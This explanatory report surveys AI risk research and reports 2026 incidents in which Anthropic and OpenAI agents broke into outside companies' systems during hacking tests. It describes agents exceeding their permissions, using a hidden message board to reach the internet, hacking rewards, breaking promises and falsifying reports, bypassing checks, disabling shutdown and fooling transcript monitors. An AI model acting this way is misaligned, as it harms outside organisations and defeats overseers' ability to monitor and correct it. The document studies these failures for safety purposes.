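Researchers at MIT built *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of 1,725 potential risks extracted from earlier documents, to organise the many existing lists. They were able to classify 1,480 of the risks (86 per cent) by entity (what causes the risk), intent and timing. Another 136 descriptions gave too little information, and 87 did not describe a risk. One earlier list, for instance, had an entry that read "Governance - Regulation" without explaining how regulation was a risk.

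Asking about cause and intent separately avoids some of the problems with single labels, because an analyst can record that an AI system caused a harm before deciding whether the harm was intentional. But the repository counts descriptions of risks in documents, so a risk that appears in 50 of them may never have hurt anyone.

### AI safety and AI ethics

The division between AI safety researchers and AI ethics researchers is older than these schemes. AI ethics deals with moral and social problems in how people build and use AI, such as unfairness and loss of privacy. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, measured how much the two fields engage with each other.

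For AI ethics, they took all 1,775 papers from the field's two main conferences since both began in 2018. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they started with the peer-reviewed safety papers they had collected for an earlier review and added work by 35 laboratories and individual researchers, much of it not peer reviewed. This gave them 1,780 safety papers, and 3,555 papers altogether, up to July 2025.

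A language model, GPT-6 Luna, then gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4. The engagement score measures how directly a paper discusses the other field's positions. The integration score measures how far it combines the concerns and methods of both fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh treated scores of 1 and 2 as low and 3 and 4 as high, which sorted the papers into four groups. They left out 19 papers whose full text they could not obtain.

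| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| **Low engagement** | Disengaged: 3,373 papers (95.4 per cent) | Coexisting: 72 papers |
| **High engagement** | Confronting: 32 papers | Bridging: 59 papers |

A coexisting paper covers both safety and ethics concerns without discussing the tensions between them. A bridging paper works on a problem the two fields share. A confronting paper rejects the other field's approach, for example by arguing that people who fear loss of control assume AI systems work better than they often do. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to be confronting (1.48 per cent against 0.34 per cent). Safety papers were about twice as likely to be coexisting or bridging.

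A paper rated "disengaged" may still mention the other field, because a passing citation earns only a 2 for engagement. About 40 per cent of safety papers and 25 per cent of ethics papers mention the other field. It is also unclear how much engagement to expect. A paper that proves a theorem about robust training may have no reason to discuss discrimination in hiring, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh give no figure for any other pair of neighbouring fields.

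### How far to trust the scores

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked the language model's scores by scoring 272 papers themselves. These were the 172 that the model had first put in one of the three small groups and 100 chosen at random from the disengaged group. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was at first only 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. Where they disagreed with the model, they read its reasons and changed their own scores if convinced. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62, but by then their scores were no longer independent of the model's.

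The check is also weak evidence about how many bridging or confronting papers the model missed. Even if the model had classified all 100 random papers correctly, its error rate in the disengaged group could still be around 3 per cent, because at that rate a sample of 100 would contain no errors about one time in twenty (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). That would be about 100 of the group's 3,373 papers. Moving them to other groups would still leave about 92.5 per cent of all papers disengaged, but it could completely change the relative sizes of the three small groups. The main finding is therefore much more secure than the small groups' counts of 72, 59 and 32.

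The choice of papers probably also makes the fields look further apart than they are. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh excluded "sociotechnical AI safety", a newer line of work that brings social science into safety research and where the two fields would naturally overlap. They also left out internet forums, where much of the argument between them may take place.

Their study shows that the fields often work on the same problems from different directions. On distributional shift, for instance, safety researchers mostly ask how much worse a system performs in new conditions, while ethics researchers ask whether it becomes less fair. Papers that engage closely with the other field tend to discuss whose values an AI system should follow and rarely deal with engineering. About 20 per cent of the disengaged papers address resistance to attacks and similar kinds of robustness, but none of the 59 bridging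 papers do.

### The case for separate teams

It makes sense to divide the work because the risks differ. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that misalignment, harmful use, organisational failure and competition can have different causes and call for different safeguards. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued in 2019 that the people who can help also differ. Someone who tests whether a model could help make a biological weapon needs to know which laboratory steps novices fail at, but that knowledge is of little use for finding out why a van misreads cargo bikes.

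Teams also need different evidence for misuse and for mistakes. A developer can rule out some kinds of misuse by showing that a model is not capable enough to enable them, but for mistakes it usually has to show that the system is capable enough to do its job.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh accept that separate fields can be useful. Researchers can follow parallel lines of inquiry without forcing them into one framework, and they can concentrate on concrete results instead of arguing about values. The main disadvantage is that two teams may each be responsible for only part of a problem.

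### Problems that fall between teams

A remedy for one kind of harm can make another kind worse. Shah and colleagues list greater capability as one remedy for mistakes, but a more capable model may also be more useful to a criminal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. They think alignment can in principle avoid this side effect, but that good governance, robustness and methods of controlling AI systems are essential for reducing the danger in the meantime.

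Suppose an agent receives 1,000 requests, 10 of them from criminals, and does what the user wants 90 per cent of the time. It fails 99 honest users and helps 9 criminals. After more training it does what the user wants 99 per cent of the time, so it fails only about 10 honest users but helps nearly all 10 criminals. A team that measured only how often the agent failed honest users would report a large improvement. Whether the change was worthwhile depends on what the extra criminal can do with the agent's help, and on whether another team has trained the agent to recognise and refuse such requests.

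Safeguards for safety and for ethics can also conflict. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite research in which methods for reducing abusive language biased a model's predictions against marginalised groups, and a proof that training a system to be both robust and private is harder than training it to be only one of these. Of the 163 papers that engaged with or drew on both fields, only six discussed whether individually safe AI systems remain safe when many of them interact.

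Other problems may be missed because each group expects another to handle them. Bengio and colleagues note that AI systems perform worse in languages that are less common in their training data. Suppose a chatbot gives sound medical advice in English but dangerous advice in Yoruba. The harm is probably too small for Shah and colleagues, who consider only severe harm to humanity and leave mistakes to ordinary engineering. Bengio and colleagues would cover it as a reliability failure, but they no longer cover bias. The British and American institutes have put security first since they were renamed. An ethics researcher might show that the advice is unfair to Yoruba speakers but lack the access to the model needed to find out why.

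Specialists could keep specialising, and most of the conflicts would still come to light if somebody with the authority to delay release tested the finished system for every kind of harm after each team had added its safeguards. The agent that became better at following orders would then have to pass the misuse tests again, and the medical chatbot would have to pass its tests in Yoruba. Shah and colleagues recommend combining remedies when a danger spans several of their risk areas, but leave measures designed specifically for such combinations to future work.

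## Whether capable models fail by error or by pursuing the wrong goal, 2025 and 2026

A single failure rarely shows whether an AI system made an error or pursued a goal its developers did not want. If a delivery van passes too close to a cyclist, its software may have misjudged the distance, or it may have learned to pass closely because that saves time. Sending the van past the same cyclist 30 times would help to tell these apart, because a misjudgement would probably vary from run to run, while a learned habit would show up nearly every time.

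Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to language models in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They asked whether very capable systems will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" whose actions further no goal. Both kinds of failure are accidents, but they call for different remedies.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

Bias is the difference between a system's average result and the right one, so it reflects the mistake that recurs in every run. Variance measures how far the runs scatter around that average. Total error is the squared bias plus the variance, and Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as the share of total error that comes from variance.

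Incoherence is the share of a system's error that comes from inconsistency between runs, and it doesn't measure how large the error is. Suppose repeated runs of one task give a squared bias of 0.10 and a variance of 0.30. The total error is 0.40 and the incoherence is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. A second system with a squared bias of 0.03 and a variance of 0.01 has a total error of 0.04, a tenth of the first system's, and an incoherence of 0.25.

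For programming tasks, the researchers recorded whether an agent's code passed each automatic test. If the agent passes a test in a share p of its runs, the error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p), so the incoherence for that test, which is the variance divided by the error, is p. An agent that passes in 20 runs out of 30 has an incoherence of two-thirds. If it never passes, its incoherence is zero, even if it wrote different faulty code each time. Low incoherence can therefore mean that the agent consistently pursues a wrong goal or that it lacks the ability to pass the test.

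### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all current in summer 2025 but now well out of date. They answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repaired 500 real software faults, and answered questions such as whether they would accept being disconnected. The researchers usually ran each task at least 30 times.

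The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors were. Models also tend to reason longer on harder questions, so Hägele and colleagues compared runs above and below the median length on the same question. Accuracy was about the same in both groups, but the longer runs were substantially more incoherent. A larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4, but this effect was much weaker.

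The results on model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on questions of every difficulty. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose, though this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models, from 47,000 to 5 million weights, to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the goal sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

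Averaging several attempts reduces variance but not bias. In the example with an incoherence of 0.75, averaging four independent attempts would cut the variance from 0.30 to 0.075 and the total error from 0.40 to 0.175, but the squared bias would remain 0.10. Reliability engineering, which uses repeated checks and independent backups, therefore works much better against inconsistent errors than against consistent ones, which every copy of the model is likely to share. Averaging also has limits for agents, because actions such as deleting a database can't be averaged.

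### A forecast of industrial accidents

Hägele and colleagues think their results give some support to the view that failures of future AI systems will resemble industrial accidents, and will less often come from a system that steadily pursues a goal nobody trained it to have. Their example is an AI system that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

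The comparison is loose because many industrial accidents come from consistent faults. For example, the Mars Polar Lander's software would have shut off the engines on any descent that produced the same signals from the legs. A plant operator's distraction is closer to the small, unforeseen failures in what Perrow calls normal accidents.

They also conclude that research on reward hacking and badly chosen objectives becomes relatively more important. They reach this conclusion by dividing bias into two parts: the model's departure from its training objective, and that objective's departure from what the developers wanted. Greater capability should reduce the first part, along with variance, but not the second. The experiments cannot show how large the second part is in practice, because the researchers chose tasks with clear right answers.

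### What the measure leaves out

Critics responded quickly on the forum LessWrong. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM objected that the paper's "incoherence" has little to do with the ordinary meaning of the word. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent. The measure can also miss coherence that matters. Suppose an agent adopts a different unwanted plan in each of ten runs and carries out each one competently for hours. It would score as highly incoherent because its results vary widely between runs, even though it steadily pursued a wrong goal in every run.

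One of the researchers agreed that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The researcher also said they had not studied whether errors within a single run are related, and that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for superintelligent systems. The team then revised the paper and its online summary, and the paper now uses the term "error-incoherence".

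RobertM also thought the paper overstated its results on model size. In the Gemma 3 family, for example, incoherence fell as models got larger on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest group. The revised summary describes the relationship between size and incoherence as inconsistent, which fits the evidence better.

A more serious objection is that a small systematic part of a model's error may account for most of the danger. RobertM imagined a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Its incoherence is above 0.999, but that is hardly reassuring if the bias reflects a consistent effort to work against people. The team replied that this would still be a much better position, because an unwanted goal would be less likely to stay the same across copies of the model or over time, unless training had directly rewarded it.

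That reply is reasonable about how often such failures occur, but risk also depends on how severe they are. Suppose an agent fails 1,000 times. In 999 cases it makes scattered programming mistakes that cost $100 each to repair, or $99,900 in total. In the other case it copies a customer's passwords to an outside server, which it would do whenever a particular opportunity arose, at a cost of $1 million. This one systematic failure causes about 91 per cent of the loss, although it is only 0.1 per cent of the failures.

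Other critics questioned what causes the inconsistency. *Another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* accepts that longer reasoning is associated with more incoherence, but suggests that the questions may explain this rather than the models. On many questions, a short plausible argument can support only one or two of the answers, while a longer one can support several. Answers would then vary more across longer runs, no matter who or what was reasoning. Comparing runs of the same question does not rule this out.

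*the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure merges failures with different remedies. An agent may lose track of a safety instruction it read much earlier, may never look for information that would have revealed a danger, or may understand the situation and choose badly. The post proposes repeating the failed runs with changes. If the agent behaves well when the instruction is restated just before the decision, it had lost track of it. If it behaves well when given an explicit way to ask for more information, it had failed to look. If it still behaves badly after both changes, that points to a problem with its values. The post predicts that lost instructions explain most of the incoherence, but it reports no experiment to support this. The proposed test is still more useful to an engineer than a single ratio, because each result suggests a repair.

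### Models that learn to please the grader

Tests may not reveal that a model consistently pursues the wrong goal. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader often scores a model's work. A model that aims to do what its developers intend will behave the same as one that aims for a high score, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to test whether a model follows the preferences of its grader or those of OpenAI's leadership. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred double quotation marks in computer code and the leadership preferred single ones. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies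 then wrote code for the same tasks. If the first copy used double quotation marks much more often than the second, the model was following the grader's preferences.

The documents had to describe a grader whose preferences conflicted with someone else's. A model that learned only which style the grader liked might assume that users liked it too, and adopt it to help them. The researchers also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, because a capable model may recognise this as a test.

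The researchers tested the method on three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, each trained to please a different target: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right target, but the version trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers think this version's training had not fully worked.

They then applied the method to four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from successive stages of one reinforcement-learning run, which trained for capability and included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later snapshots sided more with the grader when it conflicted with users, leadership or an invented European law. Their choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed comparatively little. The shift toward the grader was clear on short programming problems but small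 or uncertain on some of the longer tasks.

Quotation marks are harmless, so Højmark and colleagues repeated the experiment to test honesty instead. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but could then complete its task only by breaking that promise.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty | Difference |
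|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second task, in which the model could avoid trouble by falsifying reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern.

These figures also show a weakness in using incoherence to forecast accidents. If the runs count as repeats of one task, and keeping the promise counts as the right result, incoherence equals the share of promises kept. It is 0.13 for the late snapshot that expects rewards for finishing and 0.91 for the one that expects rewards for honesty. Someone who tested only the second would see rare, apparently random lapses, even though the model's honesty depended heavily on what it expected the grader to reward.

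Taking a majority vote across repeated runs would not fix this. With three independent runs of the first model, the majority would choose to break the promise about 95 per cent of the time (0.87³ + 3 × 0.87² × 0.13). A better objective would help more, since the late snapshot usually kept its promise when it expected honesty to be rewarded. But it might stop doing so once it concluded that nobody was grading. More varied training may not remove the tendency either, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader wants earns as much reward as one that has the intended goal. Developers therefore need ways to identify a model's goals, as well as better scores.

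Training that rewards cheating seems to strengthen a model's tendency to shift towards what the grader prefers. Outside researchers trained a version of gpt-oss-120b to hack its rewards, and it shifted towards the grader's preferred coding style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the average shift rose less, from 2 to 15 points.

The o3 results come from an old model that never received the safety training given to released products. A commenter on *measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, a forum post about the study, expected such training to make a model favour its developer. The commenter also pointed out that a company's leadership would be unlikely to have strong views on quotation marks. The honesty experiment partly addresses the point about quotation marks, but the effect of safety training still needs to be tested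 on finished models.

### When nobody checks the whole

Agents increasingly work in groups, and a group's failure may not be attributable to any one agent. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Under the instructions, the program had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less.

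The program could not meet both goals, and the experiment measured which one the agents gave up. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so even a perfect choice of patients would cost an average of (27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient.

Each team had a project manager and eight programmers, who worked on separate parts and could not talk to one another. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models tested, teams caught 59 percentage points less of the sepsis than a single agent. The difference was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, a news recommender that had to balance readership against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while teams of the other models fell 12 to 17 points behind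 a single agent. A model's behaviour alone or in one kind of team is therefore a poor guide to its behaviour in another kind of team.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in groups to leave a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, and so less likely to discover that it missed patients. They were also less likely to fix the problem when they did discover it. Single agents outscored teams by an average of 24 points across the five models. The difference fell to 4 points after the researchers controlled for whether any agent had tested the program, found the harm and tried to repair it. This is a statistical association based on another language model's reading of the transcripts, and it was much weaker for the news recommender.

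Each programmer's behaviour was sensible in one respect, since an agent that rewrites others' work uninvited can also cause accidents, so the remedy is mainly organisational. Asking agents to review each other's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems, and a group chat helped only some models. The most dependable fix was to make one programmer responsible for the whole system's safety, with authority to change any file, and to have the manager write a safety specification for everyone. With both measures in place, teams on the sepsis task were about as cautious as single agents. The same measures worked best when teams of Opus 4.1 agents wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients.

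The study covers only Anthropic's models and treats the single agent's choice as the right one. A team that misses more sepsis cases also spends less, so the gap partly reflects a different compromise between two demands that can't both be met. But the teams did not weigh the danger before settling on that compromise, and often no agent had checked how many patients the program would miss.

### Agents that serve different people

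The agents in those teams shared a task. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that each serve a different person but draw on the same limited resource. They built 77 scenarios in four settings and compared teams of such agents with a single coordinator that serves everyone.

| Setting | What the users share | Result for Opus 5: coordinator | Result for Opus 5: team that can communicate |
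|---|---|---|---|
| Research computing | A budget for overnight jobs | 64% of the best possible value | 30% |
| Software release | A queue for merging code before a deadline | 92% of the best possible value | 81% |
| Clinic | A full appointment calendar | 84% of urgent cases handled properly | 71% |
| Personal assistants | A group food order or booking | Honoured one user's special request about twice as often as teams, averaged over models | |

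The causes differed by setting. In research computing, agents often did nothing, and the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 per cent as teams grew from four to sixteen agents. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher overall, so a team can improve its total score by treating some users badly.

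At the clinic, Opus 5 agents often booked an urgent patient for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. With clearer instructions to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from relatives and finish the booking before ending the call, the team handled 95 per cent of cases properly and did better than the coordinator.

A leader helped with the computing budget but not with group orders. In the group orders, the user's request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but the agent often ordered before the message had entered the text it was working from.

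These failures fall between accidents and structural risk. If one company runs all the agents, a manager can appoint a leader or rewrite the instructions, and a bad result is an accident in a system somebody designed. When the agents belong to strangers using the same booking site, nobody may be in charge of all of them. Each user has a reason to send an agent that puts that user first, and the site's owner may be the only one able to impose rules.

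Paliskara and colleagues also reran group orders and bookings in which Opus 5 teams had ignored the special request. When nothing was changed, 45.5 per cent of the reruns honoured the request, so chance played a large part in the original failures. Letting only a designated leader place the order barely raised the rate, to 47.4 per cent. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages raised it to 73.1 per cent.

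## The agent break-ins of 2026 and the dispute over what kind of failure they were

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their AI agents had entered other organisations' computer systems during security tests. The break-ins were accidents, because nobody at either company wanted those organisations attacked and the agents did not behave as their designers intended. Outside researchers and politicians disagreed about what had gone wrong, and Anthropic changed its own diagnosis within six weeks.

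### Four incidents in Anthropic's tests

Before releasing a model, AI companies test how well it can hack, partly to decide which safeguards it needs. Anthropic used "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a machine to find hidden information. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises, Anthropic's model Claude had internet access, even though its instructions described a simulation without it. The instructions also didn't specify which systems Claude was allowed to attack.

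Anthropic began checking its records two days after OpenAI reported a break-in. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, describes three incidents among 141,006 test runs. Anthropic found a fourth in August while gathering records for outside investigators.

| Model | What it did | How its written reasoning described the target |
|---|---|---|
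| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems, then entered a security company's database | Part of a simulation |
| An internal research model | Lost contact with its assigned target, went looking for it and broke into an unrelated company | Part of a simulation, until it recognised a real company and stopped |
| Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one and copied its users' data | A real company that was part of the exercise |
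| An early version of Opus 4.6 | Made its own target unreachable, tried to quit with a command that didn't work, and entered an outsider's system | Part of the exercise |

### Anthropic's two diagnoses

On 30 July Anthropic judged the first three incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It had told the models that they had no internet access, so they had some reason to treat real systems as simulated. It saw no sign that any model was pursuing a goal of its own. It was also somewhat reassured that the internal research model, the newest of the three, had stopped by itself.

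On 9 September, Anthropic withdrew that judgement, saying it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now named two forms of misalignment, biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively in ways that justify its actions, and recklessness, a tendency to keep working at a task even when this could cause harm. By then it had searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as serious.

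Part of the evidence came from showing fresh copies of Mythos 5 the outputs it had received during the attack, one at a time. The copies classified 79 per cent of these outputs as probably coming from real systems. During the attack, the model had clearly recognised signs of real systems in only about 1 per cent of its actions. It could therefore interpret the signs correctly but seldom did so during the task.

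Anthropic also edited the transcripts, restarted the models from chosen points and counted what they did next.

| Model | Change to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Stronger signs that the internet was real | It said the target might be real in 88% of re-runs, up from 11%, but went ahead about as often as before |
| Mythos 5 | A line stating outright that the system was on the public internet | It never published the package by the original route, though in 22% of re-runs it looked for a simulated one |
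| Mythos 5 | A reminder of which targets were allowed | It stopped in 90% of re-runs if the reminder came last, and in 40% if it came three turns earlier |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was years old | It acted against the company in 67% of re-runs, compared with 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system forbidding access | It acted in 23% of re-runs, almost always only to read data |
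| Internal research model | None; restarted where it had originally stopped | It stopped within ten actions in 5.5% of re-runs |

Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 evidently needed different corrections. Opus 4.7 already described its target as real, and being told that it had no permission changed its behaviour. Fairly strong evidence changed what Mythos 5 wrote but not what it did.

The last row undermines the comfort Anthropic took in July. If every further ten actions gave the internal model an independent 5.5 per cent chance of stopping, it would have needed about 120 actions to reach an even chance of having stopped (1 − 0.945^12 ≈ 0.49). If a model that carries on once is likely to carry on again, it might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which of these is closer to the truth.

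Anthropic acknowledges a weakness in the re-runs. Each starts with a long record of what the model has already done, so the model may partly be continuing a pattern. Anthropic therefore also built a simulated exercise that its models could attempt from the beginning. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82 per cent of 150 runs. The rate was 31 per cent for Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1, both newer models.

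These rates are weak evidence about ordinary use, because another AI system was trying to provoke bad behaviour. In every harmful run, the model's reasoning also correctly treated the setting, or at least the people in it, as fake. The gap between Mythos 5 and the newer models is more informative, but its cause is unclear. In a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute in July, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise tests.

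Anthropic has some evidence that training played a role. It made two versions of Mythos 5, one of which practised on some impossible tasks where it was rewarded only for accepting failure. The version trained without those tasks scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. Anthropic now says that leaving out the tasks was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour.

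It still believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as planned. The two diagnoses are compatible, much as the Uber crash had both a perception fault and a missing backup. The open connection explains how the models could reach real companies, but not why Mythos 5 went through hundreds of steps, including a search for money to pay for a phone number, to publish a package that it had described as a real attack if the internet was real.

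The second diagnosis also revealed a weakness that better isolation would not have fixed. One of Anthropic's monitors, an AI system that reviews transcripts afterwards, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 attack. It flagged about 1 per cent of the model's actions because it accepted the model's written claims that everything was simulated. When researchers removed the written reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

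### OpenAI's agents and their message board

OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. They were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but they found flaws in a shared internal service and used it to leave one another messages and reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the incident at OpenAI's offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

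As with Anthropic, the earliest accounts were the mildest. In late July, Fortune (2026) suggested that the models might not have considered their work cheating. Wijk and colleagues later found that agents had recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined in because they expected it to help the group.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names four patterns of misalignment: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. Agents had no rewarded way to stop when a task was impossible, and their message board provides evidence that they persisted. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22 per cent), but these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed there.

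The fourth pattern resembled the diffusion of responsibility that Srinivasan and colleagues measured in teams. One agent noted that its task did not cover harming a real company's systems, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation. Some agents refused to take part.

OpenAI and the outside investigators describe the agents' motive somewhat differently. OpenAI says a primary motive was to look for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many already had the right answer by cheating but expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the attack could not have raised their scores. If Wijk and colleagues are right, hiding the answers better would not have removed the agents' main reason to attack.

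The organisational failures were more ordinary. OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but had not applied them to these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. The people handling a related outage in early July did not understand what those signs meant, so they repaired the service and the tests resumed. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an alert in June had not stopped the testing either. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in, and OpenAI took four more days to connect the intrusion to its own agents.

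Anthropic's models went through an open connection, and closing it would have been enough to isolate them. OpenAI had built and tested a barrier, but its agents found previously unknown flaws in it. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

### What each definition would have investigators fix

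None of this was misuse. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* contrasts the case with an earlier espionage campaign that people directed, although Claude carried out most of the operations by itself. But investigators would examine different parts of the case depending on whether they applied the main definitions of accident, structural or security risk.

| Approach | Verdict on the break-ins | What to fix first |
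|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues | Accidents, because the systems departed harmfully from the task their designers had in mind | Training and scoring |
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Accidents that may have structural causes | Rules that bind every developer |
| Krueger | Foreseeable results of the companies' choices | The companies' duty to act on warnings |
| Lin and colleagues | Safety failures, because no person intended harm, that caused security breaches elsewhere | Model behaviour, then the barriers around it |

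There is good evidence of a fault in training. OpenAI found that during one training run, agents increasingly probed the limits of their environment and were rewarded for it. Anthropic tested models in a simplified recreation of the Hugging Face attack. None of its eight standard models carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 deliberately trained to hack its rewards did so in 38 per cent of runs. Anthropic also suspects a form of distributional shift. Because its models do much of their training in simulated settings, they may tend to treat a setting as simulated whenever it is unclear whether it is real.

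There is less evidence of structural causes. Several developers have had such incidents, which suggests that the problem isn't one company's carelessness. Anthropic's choice of the more usable version of Mythos 5 looks like a response to ordinary commercial pressure. But neither company blames a rival's schedule for a missing safeguard, so the case for common rules rests more on the number of developers involved than on proof that they were racing each other.

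Krueger's question, whether the developers knew or should have known, has different answers for the two companies. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not indicated misalignment this severe, although the company had seen milder forms. OpenAI had its own staff's observations from May. IAPS also cites media reports that OpenAI had been warned its training approach could lead to incidents like this one. A letter published by Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) quotes an OpenAI employee who told *Time* that related incidents "have been happening for a while".

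The words used to describe agents can obscure this question. After the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the groups on the message board "civilizations", critics complained that this drew attention away from OpenAI's lax security and monitoring. A commentator at Fortune (2026) accepted their point but thought the comparison helped non-technical people understand the danger.

The boundary between safety and security is the hardest to apply to this case. Like human attackers, the agents adapted to defences. They had a new message board running by 8 July, the day OpenAI finished rebuilding the service they had been using. Judged by their cause, the break-ins were accidents, but preventing them requires security methods, such as treating a model as an untrusted insider, as Shah and colleagues advise.

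### Finding out why a model did it

*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, uses the term "model forensics" for the work of telling misalignment from mistakes, as Shah and colleagues define them. Its example is a model that deletes the code that monitors it. If the model was only trying to speed up a program, a simple filter that asks a person to approve deletions should be enough. If it was trying to escape oversight, it will look for a way around the filter, so the developer needs stronger and more expensive measures.

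The post lists ten cases of alarming behaviour that turned out to have harmless explanations. In one, models working on mathematics problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down. They stopped doing so once the instructions made clear that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the problems.

Investigators can compare explanations by working out what each one predicts. In one of the post's examples, a model called Kimi K2 Thinking had to make a small change to some software, but a check blocked the change because of errors already in the code. In 13 per cent of runs, the model bypassed the check, against its instructions. If it was avoiding work, it should have bypassed the check less often when there were fewer errors to fix, and it did. If it had misunderstood the instructions, it should sometimes have advised against fixing the errors when asked what someone else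 should do, but it never did. The researchers then let the model choose how widely others would review its work. A model that knew it had done wrong might have chosen a narrow review after cheating. Kimi did not, which suggests that it was avoiding work without trying to deceive anyone, although it may have recognised that it was being tested.

The same approach gives a mixed result for Mythos 5. If the model was honestly mistaken, it should have changed course as the evidence against its belief grew, but its behaviour hardly changed until someone stated outright that the internet was real. If it was knowingly breaking the rules, it should have carried on even after that statement, or tried to hide its actions. It mostly stopped, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. A court might call this wilful blindness in a person, and neither "mistake" nor "misalignment" describes it well.

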